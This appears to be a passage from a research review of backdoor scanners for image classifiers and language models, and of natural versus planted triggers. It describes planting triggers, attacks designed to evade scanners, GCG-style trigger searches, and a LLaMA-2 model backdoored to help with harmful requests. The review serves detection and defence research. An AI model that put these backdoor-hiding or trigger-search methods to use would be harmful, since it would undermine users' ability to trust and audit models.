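Yang and colleagues added the penalty to several scanners, including Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MMBD. PT-RED looks for the smallest change that makes the network classify pictures of one class as another. MMBD looks for the input with the largest margin for each class and flags a class whose margin is unusually large. They tested the scanners on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

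They trained ten clean networks for each dataset and ten tampered ones for each attack, and scanned every network five times from different random starting points. A detection counted only if the scanner also named the right target class. The table gives the average detection rate over the attacks with triggers meant for every class, eight on the first two datasets and seven on the third.

| Dataset | Scanner | Backdoors detected, without and with the penalty | Clean scans flagged, without and with the penalty |
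|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 55%, 69% | 28%, 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | PT-RED | 45%, 56% | 38%, 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMBD | 72%, 85% | 14%, 4% |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 64%, 73% | 38%, 26% |
| GTSRB | PT-RED | 60%, 70% | 58%, 34% |
| GTSRB | MMBD | 64%, 83% | 24%, 14% |
| TinyImageNet | Neural Cleanse | 58%, 64% | 90%, 72% |
| TinyImageNet | PT-RED | 43%, 61% | 0%, 0% |
| TinyImageNet | MMBD | 69%, 82% | 22%, 12% |

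Unlike EX-RAY, the penalty usually reduced both missed backdoors and false positives. The average detection rate rose in all nine rows, while false positives fell in seven and rose slightly in one. But even with the penalty, Neural Cleanse still flagged 72% of the scans of clean TinyImageNet networks, so the penalty does not fix a scanner that works badly on a dataset. The false positive rates are also imprecise. For example, MMBD's 4% on CIFAR-10 is 2 out of 50 scans, which cover only ten networks.

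The detection rates are low partly because the attackers tampered with as few training images as they could while keeping the attack effective. One attack on CIFAR-10 slightly coarsens the image's colours. MMBD with the penalty found 36% of this attack's backdoors when the attacker tampered with 1% of the images, and 88% when the attacker tampered with 10%.

Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to find without knowing about the penalty. In one version of the patch attack, Yang and colleagues relabelled stamped pictures from a single victim class and added stamped pictures from other classes with their correct labels, so the network learned to ignore the trigger in those classes. Detection fell from 96% to 70%, and to 46% when they tripled the number of correctly labelled stamped pictures.

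### Comparison with a repaired network

Lukas and Kerschbaum first make a substitute for the missing clean copy by retraining the suspect network on a small set of trusted pictures. The retraining pushes the network's internal features away from their old arrangement while keeping its weights close to the originals and its accuracy high. The repaired network should still recognise every class but no longer respond to a planted trigger.

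The method, which they call calibrated trigger inversion, then searches for a pattern δ that works before the repair and fails after it. For each class *t* it minimises

$$\ell\big(t, f(x+\delta)\big) + \ell\big(y, f_r(x+\delta)\big)$$

where *f* is the original network, $f_r$ the repaired one and *y* the picture's true label. The aeroplane-shaped pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered should do badly here, because a repaired network that still recognises aeroplanes would probably respond to it too.

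This assumes that repair removes planted triggers and leaves natural ones in place. Liu and colleagues found some independent evidence for that using a different kind of repair. They took five clean and five tampered CIFAR-10 networks, stamped recovered triggers onto correctly labelled pictures and retrained the networks on them. The average size of the trigger needed afterwards rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Repairing the natural triggers also reduced accuracy more, by 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0. Repair therefore weakened natural triggers too, though by less, so a natural pattern weakened by repair could still look planted.

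Lukas and Kerschbaum report only AUCs, which do not determine a false positive rate. For six attacks on CIFAR-10, these range from 0.65 to 0.76. Even at 0.76, a clean network would look more suspicious than a tampered one in about a quarter of pairs. On ImageNet, four of the six attacks had an AUC of at least 0.95 and the other two had 0.55 and 0.63, but these figures come from very few networks. Calibration did better than Neural Cleanse at every level of tampering they compared, but it is far from reliable on CIFAR-10.

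### BTI-DBF and BAN

BTI-DBF, a scanner from 2024, also divides a network's features into two groups. It learns a mask similar to that of Yang and colleagues, but uses one mask for all classes. The features the mask keeps should be benign, and the rest should belong to the backdoor. The scanner then trains a generator to alter pictures so that their benign features hardly change and the others change as much as possible. If the network assigns the altered pictures to one class, that class is the suspected target.

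*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that BTI-DBF's first step doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the search can keep nearly every feature and leave none for the backdoor. In a network with a planted patch, the mask's values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. BTI-DBF found only 5 of 20 such backdoors, but it found 18 when Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's size.

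Two groups report very different false positive rates for BTI-DBF. Xu and colleagues found no false positives in 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks with the ResNet-18 design, though even their corrected version flagged 6 of 20 with the VGG16 design. Yang and colleagues found that the method flagged every clean network, because it always names the most common class among the altered pictures as a target. When they added a threshold requiring that class to account for more than a tenth of the pictures, the method still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 network, which isn't surprising, since the most common of ten classes always accounts for at least a tenth. With the strictest threshold, it still flagged 60% of the scans. The two groups probably used different decision rules, so neither group's rates depend on the feature mask alone.

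BAN, a scanner that Xu and colleagues propose, also tests how a network responds to changes in its neurons. It alters the weights and constants of all the neurons, by up to 30% on CIFAR-10, to increase the network's errors on clean pictures as much as possible. These errors should spread over many classes in a clean network but collect in the target class in a tampered one, because the altered weights activate the backdoor. BAN then learns a feature mask with the size penalty, removes the features the mask identifies as benign and checks whether the remaining ones send most pictures to a single class. In a small four-layer test network, the target class received 3,607 of 5,000 pictures when the network had a backdoor and 419 when it did not.

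The next table shows how many of 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks each scanner flagged for each design. FeatureRE and Unicorn are two other scanners that search for triggers among internal features.

| Scanner | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unicorn | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BAN also flagged none of 20 clean networks trained on larger datasets, and it found most of the planted backdoors, at least 17 of 20 for every attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison. But its record on clean networks is hard to interpret because Neural Cleanse had no false positives in these tests either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged clean CIFAR-10 networks in 28% of scans, and in TrojAI it flagged most of the clean networks. The clean networks in the BAN tests may have had few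 natural triggers that could mislead a scanner. Running BAN on networks that Neural Cleanse wrongly flags would be a much better test.

### Planted triggers that use the target's own features

All these methods should have trouble with a trigger built from features of the target class. In the linear example, instead of planting a yellow square, an attacker could strengthen the network's response to cat-like features by changing the cat weights from (4,1,0) to (7,1,0). An input perpendicular to the clean cat pictures would then score 0, as in a clean network, and the search would find nothing.

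Liu and colleagues report a case of this kind that arose by chance. In one TrojAI network, the victim and target signs differed mainly in border color, white or red, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural and the network as clean.

They also tested a deliberate attack on EX-RAY. While planting an 8 × 8 patch in a CIFAR-10 network, they added a term to the training loss that made the activations for stamped pictures resemble those for genuine target pictures. The weight on this term set the strength of the attack. At a weight of 1, ABS with EX-RAY detected the tampered network and flagged none of 20 clean ones. At 1,000, it still detected the tampered network but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. The attacker cannot change the clean networks, so the false positives presumably come from loosening the filter until it catches the tampered one. The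 attack also lowered the tampered network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89% to 82%, which a careful user might notice.

Class subspace orthogonalization did better than expected from the linear argument. Yang and colleagues cut random 8 × 8 squares from a 16 × 16 picture of a dog's face and blended them into CIFAR-10 training pictures that they labelled as dogs. As the squares became more opaque, the average similarity between the stamped pictures and genuine dogs, measured on the dog features, rose from 0.40 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 among genuine dogs. MMBD with the penalty still found the backdoor in 90% of scans at the highest opacity and in at least 96% at every lower opacity.

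One possible reason is that the network also learned something not found on dogs in ordinary photographs, such as the edges of a pasted square. Yang and colleagues did not test this. It would also help to know how often a clean network classifies the same stamped pictures as dogs, since there is little need to plant a trigger that already works on a clean network.

Attacks that hide in the internal features by other means were more successful. One trains the network against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the activations for stamped pictures from those for clean ones. MMBD detected none of these backdoors without the penalty and 40% with it. Another attack spreads the stamped pictures out among the clean ones, and MMBD detected 4% of its backdoors without the penalty and 60% with it. These failures cast doubt on the assumption that the two kinds of features are separate,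 even though the triggers need not look like the target class.

Calibrated inversion had its lowest AUC, 0.55 on ImageNet, against an attack that uses an adversarial perturbation as its planted trigger. Such a perturbation exploits features that networks already respond to, so a repaired network may continue to respond to it. This explanation is an inference, since Lukas and Kerschbaum did not check which features were responsible.

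### Composite and other large triggers

Composite triggers are made of natural features, but usually not features of the target class. In one tampered network, the trigger combined a car and an aeroplane, and the target class was "bird". Wheels do not help a network recognise birds, so EX-RAY should still be able to identify the trigger as planted.

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY with the large trigger size limits at which ABS had flagged nearly every clean network. EX-RAY reduced the false positives from 20 to 4 of 20 clean networks for composite triggers, from 17 to 3 of 20 for reflections, and from 16 to 3 of 17 for hidden triggers on ImageNet. It wrongly cleared only one of the 16 tampered networks. In the bird example, the recovered pattern contained wheels, while a natural trigger from a clean network looked like parts of a dog and its target was "dog".

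These tests are small, but they show that EX-RAY is useful where a size limit is not. The prediction would change if the parts belonged to the target class or a similar class. For example, if the target were "truck", the car's wheels would also be a feature of the target. None of the composite results covers that case.

### Nearly identical classes

The two octagonal TrojAI signs were similar, but EX-RAY handled them correctly because the recovered pattern resembled the symbol that distinguishes them. In another clean network, the central symbols of the two signs also looked alike, so almost any small disturbance could change the network's answer. The pattern that ABS found had little to do with either symbol, and EX-RAY wrongly classified it as a planted trigger.

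Liu and colleagues describe this as one example and do not say how many of the remaining false positives have the same cause. The example shows that similarity between classes can lead to errors in two ways. A small natural feature may separate the classes, which EX-RAY can recognise, or the boundary may be so close that a pattern can cross it without any particular feature.

Researchers have barely tested the other methods this way. Xu and colleagues discuss networks that must distinguish many breeds of terrier, but they report only how well their method repairs a backdoor, not how often it flags clean networks. Yang and colleagues measured how much features overlap between CIFAR-10 classes. Images from other classes had an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.39 with the target class, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 among images in the target class. Detection worked despite this overlap, but CIFAR-10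 has no classes as similar as the two signs.

### Natural triggers outside the intrinsic features

EX-RAY can recognise a natural trigger even if it looks like noise, because it compares neurons rather than pixels. For example, it can recognise a speckled patch as natural if the patch acts on the same neurons as a junco's beak. Round 4 gives some indirect evidence that this happens. Many of the patterns that ABS found in that round worked on the few clean pictures available only by chance, so there is no reason to expect them to look like the target. EX-RAY still removed 85% of the false positives for patches.

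A natural pattern is harder to tell from a planted trigger when it works through neurons that the method does not count as part of the class. In the earlier carpet example, biased photographs gave a clean network the cat weights (4,1,2), where the third weight is for the carpet. If the user's clean pictures also show the carpet, the search has to avoid it and the cat score falls to 0. But if the user photographs ten cats on bare floors, the score stays at 2 and the clean network appears to have a planted trigger.

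No experiment has tested this directly, but the number of clean pictures affects how often clean networks are flagged. With one picture per class, MMBD with the penalty flagged 30% of scans of clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 8% with five pictures, 4% with ten and 0% with 100. A larger set covers more of what the network has learned about a class, so less of it can be mistaken for a backdoor. Yang and colleagues also blurred the clean pictures or shifted their colours, and detection of tampered networks hardly changed. But neither alteration removes a carpet from a picture, and they did not report how the altered pictures affected false positives.

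## Natural triggers in language models

The filters for image scanners are meant to identify triggers that work through a feature of the target class, such as a junco's beak. In text, a single word can be such a feature. "Refreshing" is good evidence that a film review is positive, so a network should respond to it, up to a point.

Triggers are also harder to search for in text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient descent cannot shrink a text trigger gradually, as Neural Cleanse shrinks a mask, because a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences.

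Many language models also generate text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. The target of a trigger is then a particular output, such as a fixed sentence, or a kind of behaviour, such as helping with harmful requests. This makes it harder to say when the model is at fault. A chatbot will repeat almost any harmless sentence if a user asks it to, and nobody would call that request a trigger.

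### Short triggers in clean text classifiers

Text classifiers are the simplest case because they still have a fixed list of classes. Of the 54 clean networks that Tao and colleagues searched, 14 were text classifiers from a public repository. Ten of them label film reviews as positive or negative, five trained on IMDB and five on Rotten Tomatoes. The other four sort news stories into four classes. For each network, Tao and colleagues used 40 reviews or 80 news stories to find words that made the network predict a chosen class when inserted, then tried the words on the whole test set.

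They report that all 14 networks had triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%, although in their appendix they claim this only for "most" of the triggers on film reviews. Four words were enough for a success rate above 94% on three of the Rotten Tomatoes networks, and the news classifiers needed two to six words for rates above 90%.

One trigger is the single word "tomatoes". Inserting it into positive reviews makes one clean network classify them as negative, with a reported success rate of 90% on the test reviews from both websites. The word expresses no opinion about a film, and a person would still read the review as positive.

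Tao and colleagues normally count inputs that already belong to the target class in the success rate. This matters much more with two classes than with ten, because about half of these reviews are already negative. If the 90% includes them, "tomatoes" changes the answer for only about 80% of positive reviews (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9). On the same assumption, the one-word trigger they found for another IMDB network, with a success rate of 84.78%, changes the answer for about 70%, which is still a strong effect for one word.

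Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", works in the opposite direction. When Tao and colleagues put it in front of a review that complains of a "clumsy cliché", the network classified the review as positive. A person would still see that the reviewer disliked the film, so the trigger meets the researchers' definition, but its effect comes from the meaning of its words.

Suppose a classifier adds up one number per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. If a negative review totals −5 and "refreshing" adds 2, inserting the word three times changes the label. If a positive review totals 5 and "tomatoes" adds −6, inserting the word once is enough. The arithmetic is the same, but "refreshing" should have a positive number and "tomatoes" should have one near zero. The only fault in the first case is that a few words of praise can outweigh the rest of the review.

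Tao and colleagues did not investigate why "tomatoes" has this effect. People who disliked a film may have been more likely to mention rotten tomatoes, or the website of that name. The word would then resemble the carpet in the cat photographs.

The search covered only inserted words. Attackers have also created text triggers by substituting look-alike characters, replacing words with synonyms, or rewriting the whole sentence in a particular style. Tao and colleagues left the search for natural versions of these to future work.

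### Universal adversarial triggers

Researchers found words that act as triggers in clean networks before anyone called them natural or inherent backdoors. In 2019, Wallace, Feng and colleagues introduced universal adversarial triggers, short sequences of tokens that produce a chosen prediction when added to any input. They demonstrated these triggers on text classification, reading comprehension and text generation. Unlike standard universal perturbations for images, the triggers have a specific target, so they fit Tao and colleagues' definition as long as adding them doesn't change a person's answer.

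Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe how the method gets around the lack of small steps between tokens. The search begins with a meaningless sequence such as "the the the". It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding, averaged over a batch of inputs, and uses it to predict which replacement would help most. For a token with embedding *e*, it looks for the embedding *e'* in the vocabulary that minimises

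$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e \ell$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is (1,0) and the gradient is (2,−1). Replacing the token with (0,1) should change the loss by about −2 − 1 = −3, while replacing it with (1,1) should change it by about −1, so the first replacement looks better. The search keeps several of the best candidates for each position and repeats the process.

The prediction is rough because the gradient is accurate only near the current token's embedding, and the replacement's embedding can be far away. A later method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then measures the actual loss for a random selection of them at different positions and makes the replacement with the lowest loss.

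### Excluding words that already favour the target

A scanner that uses such a search on a review classifier will find words of praise and criticism whether or not anyone has tampered with the network. Li, Yang and colleagues argue in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) that these words are false signals. In their example, a network that responds positively to "magnificent" isn't really wrong, and an attacker would avoid the word because it is too easy to notice.

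Their scanner excludes such words in two ways. It first gives each token to the original network, which has not been trained to classify reviews, and removes tokens that this network already links strongly to a class. Their thresholds removed 3,088 tokens for "positive" and 3,028 for "negative". This step relies on the original network being trustworthy.

No such list is complete, so the search also penalises tokens that resemble the target class inside the network under test. For a target class *t* and a candidate trigger *z*, it minimises

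$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

The scanner computes $M_t(z)$ by adding *z* to clean reviews of the other class and averaging the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of *t*. An effective trigger makes this average negative. The second term, $K_t(z)$, is the average cosine similarity between the network's internal activations for *z* alone and for genuine reviews of class *t*. It serves the same purpose as the penalty on intrinsic features in image scanners, which some of the same researchers developed.

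The main experiments used λ = 40. Since $M_t(z)$ lies between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.05 in similarity counts as much as the whole range of $M_t(z)$. The search therefore strongly favours candidates that do not look like the class. The planted trigger ranked in the top 20 over a wide range of λ, so the result does not depend on this exact value.

The search builds triggers one token at a time. It scores every remaining token, keeps the best 20, and pairs each of these with every remaining token in both orders. It then keeps the best 20 pairs and extends them to three tokens. With 30,000 tokens, the search scores about 1.2 million pairs instead of 900 million.

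Li and colleagues tested the scanner on ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5-small, which they trained to label film reviews. They left five copies clean and planted the phrase "Tell me seriously." in the other five as a trigger for the label "positive". The trigger worked at least 98% of the time in each of those five. They gave the scanner 50 clean reviews per class.

In all five tampered networks, "seriously" was among the five highest-ranked single tokens. The full phrase ranked first in one network and second in another, where "Overall some treat" ranked first. Single tokens that ranked high elsewhere included "honest", "relief" and the Romanian word for "healthy". Even with both kinds of exclusion, words naturally linked to praise can therefore rank close to or above a planted trigger.

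To decide whether a network has a backdoor, the scanner compares the two classes by how many clean reviews the best five candidates send to each and how confident the network is in those wrong answers. This separated all five tampered networks from the clean ones, with no false positives. Li and colleagues plot 20 points to show this, two for each network, but with two classes the second point is just the first with its signs reversed, so the result is based on ten networks.

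They list the recovered tokens only for the tampered networks. A list for the clean networks would show whether the best candidates there were leftover words of praise or words more like "tomatoes". Neither exclusion is designed to remove a word that the original network treats as neutral and that does not resemble any genuine review. If training on biased reviews gave such a word a strong effect, the scanner would probably wrongly flag it as a planted trigger.

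### Unplanned strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge

When a backdoor's target is a sentence instead of a class, a scanner has no genuine class members for comparison. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge shows how hard it then is to recover the planted triggers. The organisers trained versions of Pythia, an openly available language model, to produce 100 harmful target strings. Each target had ten triggers, so each model contained 1,000. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

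The competition scored two things. One was how closely the output matched the target when the network received a submitted trigger, which the organisers called REASR, for reverse-engineered attack success rate. The other was recall, which measures how closely the submissions resemble the planted triggers. If *Y* is the set of planted triggers for a target and *X* the set of submitted ones, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

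BLEU is a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. A score of 1 would mean that a team had found every planted trigger exactly. Maloyan and colleagues compare several methods on the smaller of the competition's two networks, which has 1.4 billion parameters:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
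| ARCA, another token-by-token search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Most participants, including the winning team, could make the network produce the target close to 100% of the time. But their recall of the planted triggers hardly rose above the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score, because such sentences share a few words with the planted ones by accident. The teams had found many strings that worked as triggers, but almost none were the planted ones.

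Researchers could improve on a planted trigger by starting a search from it and changing some of its tokens. The organisers tried to correct this in the networks for the final phase, which made such improvements harder to find but did not eliminate them. Maloyan and colleagues also tried several loss functions that might have favoured the planted triggers, but none did.

The other strings may not be natural triggers, because every network in the competition contained planted ones and nobody ran the same search on an untouched Pythia for comparison. One team found that the search for one target was much faster when it started from the planted trigger for another, even when the two triggers and targets had nothing obvious in common. This suggests that the tampering made at least some of the strings easier to find. Training a network on 1,000 triggers might have made it more likely to produce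 these targets in general. The strings could then be more like the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues describe in tampered image networks.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between producing the target and recovering the planted trigger grows with network size, because a larger network has more ways to store a trigger, but its experiments do not test this.

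### Looking inside the network

A scanner might do better by examining how a network processes a trigger. In the TrojAI final report's section "Natural Trojans For Large Language Models", Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as harmful behaviours that arise from patterns, biases or correlations in untampered training data. They say that very few studies have examined these behaviours, but their own experiments in the section use only planted triggers. The experiments test whether such a trigger changes a network's attention scores, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

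The first experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 that an attacker had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever they ended with "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused to help with robbing a bank unless the request included this trigger. The researchers calculated the share of attention that each word received from later words, averaged over all layers. The trigger received a large share, and it stands out more because LLaMA-2 splits it into seven tokens whose shares are added up. But a full stop and the markers that separate the speakers in a conversation also received large shares, so a high share alone is a poor sign of a planted trigger.

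The second experiment made a better comparison, between a clean version of Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters and two tampered versions. One tampered version gave condescending replies to the word "thick", and the other to "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the trigger received more attention in the version where it had been planted than in the other two. This fits the idea that a planted trigger is an added association, but measuring the difference requires a clean copy of the network. Reese and colleagues did not test whether a natural trigger would also attract extra attention, and they leave natural triggers to future work.

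In another TrojAI experiment, researchers looked for a separate internal feature that responds to the trigger. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared a clean question-answering network with one in which "playfully" was a planted trigger. The active features in the tampered network changed when the trigger was present, but they changed similarly for harmless text. The experiment covered only one pair of networks, and a different autoencoder might find such a feature, but the result does not support the assumption that planted triggers have their own features.

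Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, used the same kind of features to look for triggers that are ideas instead of fixed words. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply when a prompt involved a certain idea, such as fruit. Using only the reply, they searched for a vector that produced it when added to the network's activations on unrelated prompts, then checked which features the vector resembled. This identified the trigger in all three test networks, including one where the person searching did not know in advance that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

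They then tried the method on an unmodified Llama, searching for vectors that would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. They hoped to recover the idea of Mars. Their strongest method found vectors that produced the answer, but none of the ten features most similar to each vector concerned Mars. A search in a clean network can therefore find an internal change that produces a chosen output but has no recognisable meaning, much as the search on ResNet-50 returned random pixels. These vectors are not triggers, because a user can't type them and "Phobos and Deimos" is a correct answer. But they are a reason to be cautious about inferring tampering from an uninterpretable result.

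### False positives in scanners for large models

Some recent scanners avoid the problem of natural triggers by not searching for strings that produce the target behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner exploits the fact that language networks tend to memorise training examples. It gets the network to reproduce some of them, looks for recurring pieces of text and tests these as possible triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 tampered networks and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This approach should be less likely to pick up a word such as "tomatoes", which could have a strong effect without appearing in any memorised example of an attack.

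The approach has difficulty when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a network whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the network generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that scores how further training has changed a network's weights. It flags any network that scores higher than every network in a clean set. The scanner detected every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean networks, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false positives. Unfamiliar training caused them, not a natural trigger, and users who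 download a network often don't know how it was trained.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a third scanner, which labels a network backdoored, suspicious or clean. In an initial test, it labelled all five clean networks suspicious and none backdoored. The reasons included unusual behaviour of special tokens and an unusual response to "calc.exe", the name of a Windows program. Whether these results count as false positives depends on what the user does next. If an expert has to examine every suspicious network, the scanner saved no work on the clean ones.

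The table shows the largest false positive rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the clean networks are a random sample.

| Scanner | Clean networks flagged | Upper limit on false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0 of 5 | 45% |
| Trigger in the Haystack | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, original | 2 of 6 | 73% |
| The same, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |
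| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, "backdoored" only | 0 of 5 | 45% |

None of these tests could rule out a false positive rate of 20%. The rescaled result is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers introduced the rescaling to fix errors they had already seen.

*ToxScreen* (2026) searches for strings that act as triggers by testing a large set of candidate tokens. In tampered networks, some unplanted tokens also had high success rates. The study describes these as jailbreaks, inputs that get around a network's safety training. A second test, based on curvature, removed most of these unplanted tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the matched clean network, no token stood out as much as a planted trigger.

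The study also planted the phrase "Joe Biden" as a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" worked too, with success rates of up to 97%. These two names are alternative triggers rather than natural ones. The network had apparently learned to respond to a whole category of names.

### How far the image findings carry over

The main finding carries over well to text classifiers, since clean networks also have short triggers with a strong effect. Some express the class, while others seem to be accidents of the data. But researchers have not repeated on text the tests that showed how widely image triggers are shared. "Tomatoes" worked on reviews from two websites, but researchers tried it on only one network. Testing it on the other nine review classifiers would be an easy way to check whether the word reflects a bias in film reviews or a quirk of that network.

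The evidence is much weaker for networks that generate text. The Trojan Detection Challenge found many unplanned triggers but tested no clean networks. *ToxScreen* did test one, but it tried only single tokens, a much smaller search than GCG's. Running GCG on a clean Pythia model with the challenge's 100 targets would show how much of the teams' success depended on the tampering.

Reese and colleagues also report that a detection technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt even the same general approach. They consider backdoor detection in large language models unsolved, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Natural triggers of that kind would be even harder to recognise, because there would be no fixed string to compare with the training data.

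## Whether a flag on a clean network is an error

In the TrojAI tests, every flag on a clean network counted as a false positive. Researchers disagree about whether such a flag is an error if the network does respond to a small fixed pattern.

### Three positions

Liu and colleagues consider a flag on a clean network a false warning. They argue that natural triggers follow from real differences between classes, such as those between hummingbirds and juncos, so neither the network nor its maker is to blame. They want backdoor scanners to meet the same standard as virus scanners, for which a low rate of false warnings is very important. In their view, a user should discard a tampered network but can keep using one with a natural trigger, with some care.

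Tao and colleagues are more worried about natural triggers, which they say attackers can exploit "just as effectively" as planted ones. Their definition of a trigger doesn't depend on where it came from, so on this view a scanner that flags a clean network for a natural trigger has found a real vulnerability.

Reese and colleagues take a position in between. They prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the network, whereas a clean network can have a weakness that nobody has ever used. They count the flag as a false positive but warn that an adversary could exploit the weakness. (Their terminology isn't consistent. The report's executive summary still uses "natural trojans" and says that these blur the line between a flawed network and an attacked one.)

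Liu and colleagues' argument is most convincing for pairs such as the two octagonal signs, where a network that ignored the symbol would be useless. It is less convincing for the VGG16 patch, which makes the network classify images of almost every class as a single target, because telling 1,000 classes apart doesn't obviously require that. Even if the network's maker did nothing wrong, the user still has a network that a stranger can manipulate.

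The natural triggers tested were less reliable than planted ones, so "just as effectively" also goes too far. Planted triggers in TrojAI almost always worked, while the best natural patches in the CIFAR-10 networks worked on 76% to 96% of images. An attacker who plants a trigger can also choose a convenient one, such as a Post-it. Tao and colleagues applied their natural triggers to digital images, which is easier than making them work through a camera. Natural triggers are a greater problem in one respect, though, because anyone who downloads a public network can search it for them, whereas only the attacker knows a planted trigger.

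Reese and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they call planted triggers "effectively a different class of attack". That may be true of the traffic-sign networks they tested, but it doesn't fit the VGG16 patch. They also accept that natural vulnerabilities can reach worrying success rates.

### Tampering and control

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. A user may want to know whether someone tampered with the network, which is a question about its history. Or they may want to know whether a fixed pattern can control it, which is a question about its behaviour. The same finding can be wrong for one and right for the other, as these examples from earlier sections show:

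| What the scanner finds | Did someone tamper with the network? | Can a fixed pattern control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purple polygon in TrojAI network #7 | Yes | Yes |
| Small patch in VGG16 | No | Yes |
| Symbol-like pattern in TrojAI network #123 | No | Doubtful, because swapping the symbol makes a different sign |
| Pattern in a clean network that fails on new pictures | No | No |

If a scanner flagged VGG16 because of its patch, the flag would be an error if the user wanted to know whether someone had tampered with the network, but correct if the user wanted to know whether a patch could control its output. If the pattern a scanner finds fails on new pictures, the flag is an error in either case.

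The user's concern also affects how to judge a filter such as EX-RAY, which cleared all seven clean ImageNet networks that ABS had flagged. That is a perfect result if the user wants to detect tampering, but EX-RAY may have discarded seven correct warnings if the user wants to know whether someone could control the network's output.

But a yes-or-no flag isn't much use for the question of control either. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural trigger in each of their 54 networks, so a scanner that flagged every network would have been right every time. A scanner would be more useful if it reported how small the trigger is, how often it works on new pictures and which classes it affects.

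### Defences built for planted triggers

Tao and colleagues tested several existing defences against natural triggers and found that most failed. If these defences stopped natural triggers as well as planted ones, users could apply them without finding out which kind they had.

STRIP checks each input as it arrives. It blends the input with many clean images and looks at how much the network's answers vary, using the Shannon entropy

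$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class *k*. If the network is 99% sure of one class and gives the other 1% to a second class, the entropy is about 0.08. If it divides its confidence equally among four classes, the entropy is 2. A planted trigger tends to keep producing the target class whatever image STRIP blends in, so low entropy is suspicious.

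Tao and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, then tested it on 1,000 images with natural triggers. STRIP let through fewer than 20% of the triggered images in only 4 of 20 ImageNet networks when the patches were meant to work on every class, in one network when they were aimed at one victim class, and in none when the triggers altered the features of the whole picture.

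A planted trigger is usually something foreign to the data, such as a coloured patch, whereas a natural trigger uses features the network learned from ordinary pictures. When STRIP blends in another picture, that picture's features compete with those of the natural trigger.

The strength of a trigger may matter as much as its origin. In the earlier linear example, the dog picture scored 6 points higher for dog than for cat. The natural pattern (3,0,0) shifted the scores 9 points towards cat, so the stamped picture scored 3 points higher for cat. Blending the stamped picture equally with another dog picture that has the same 6-point gap gives a picture that scores 1.5 points higher for dog, so the trigger no longer works. To change the answer after this blending, a pattern must shift the scores by more than 12 points, whether it is natural or planted. An attacker can train a network until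 the trigger is this strong, but someone searching for a natural trigger cannot change the network. Testing STRIP on planted and natural triggers of equal strength would show how much their origin matters.

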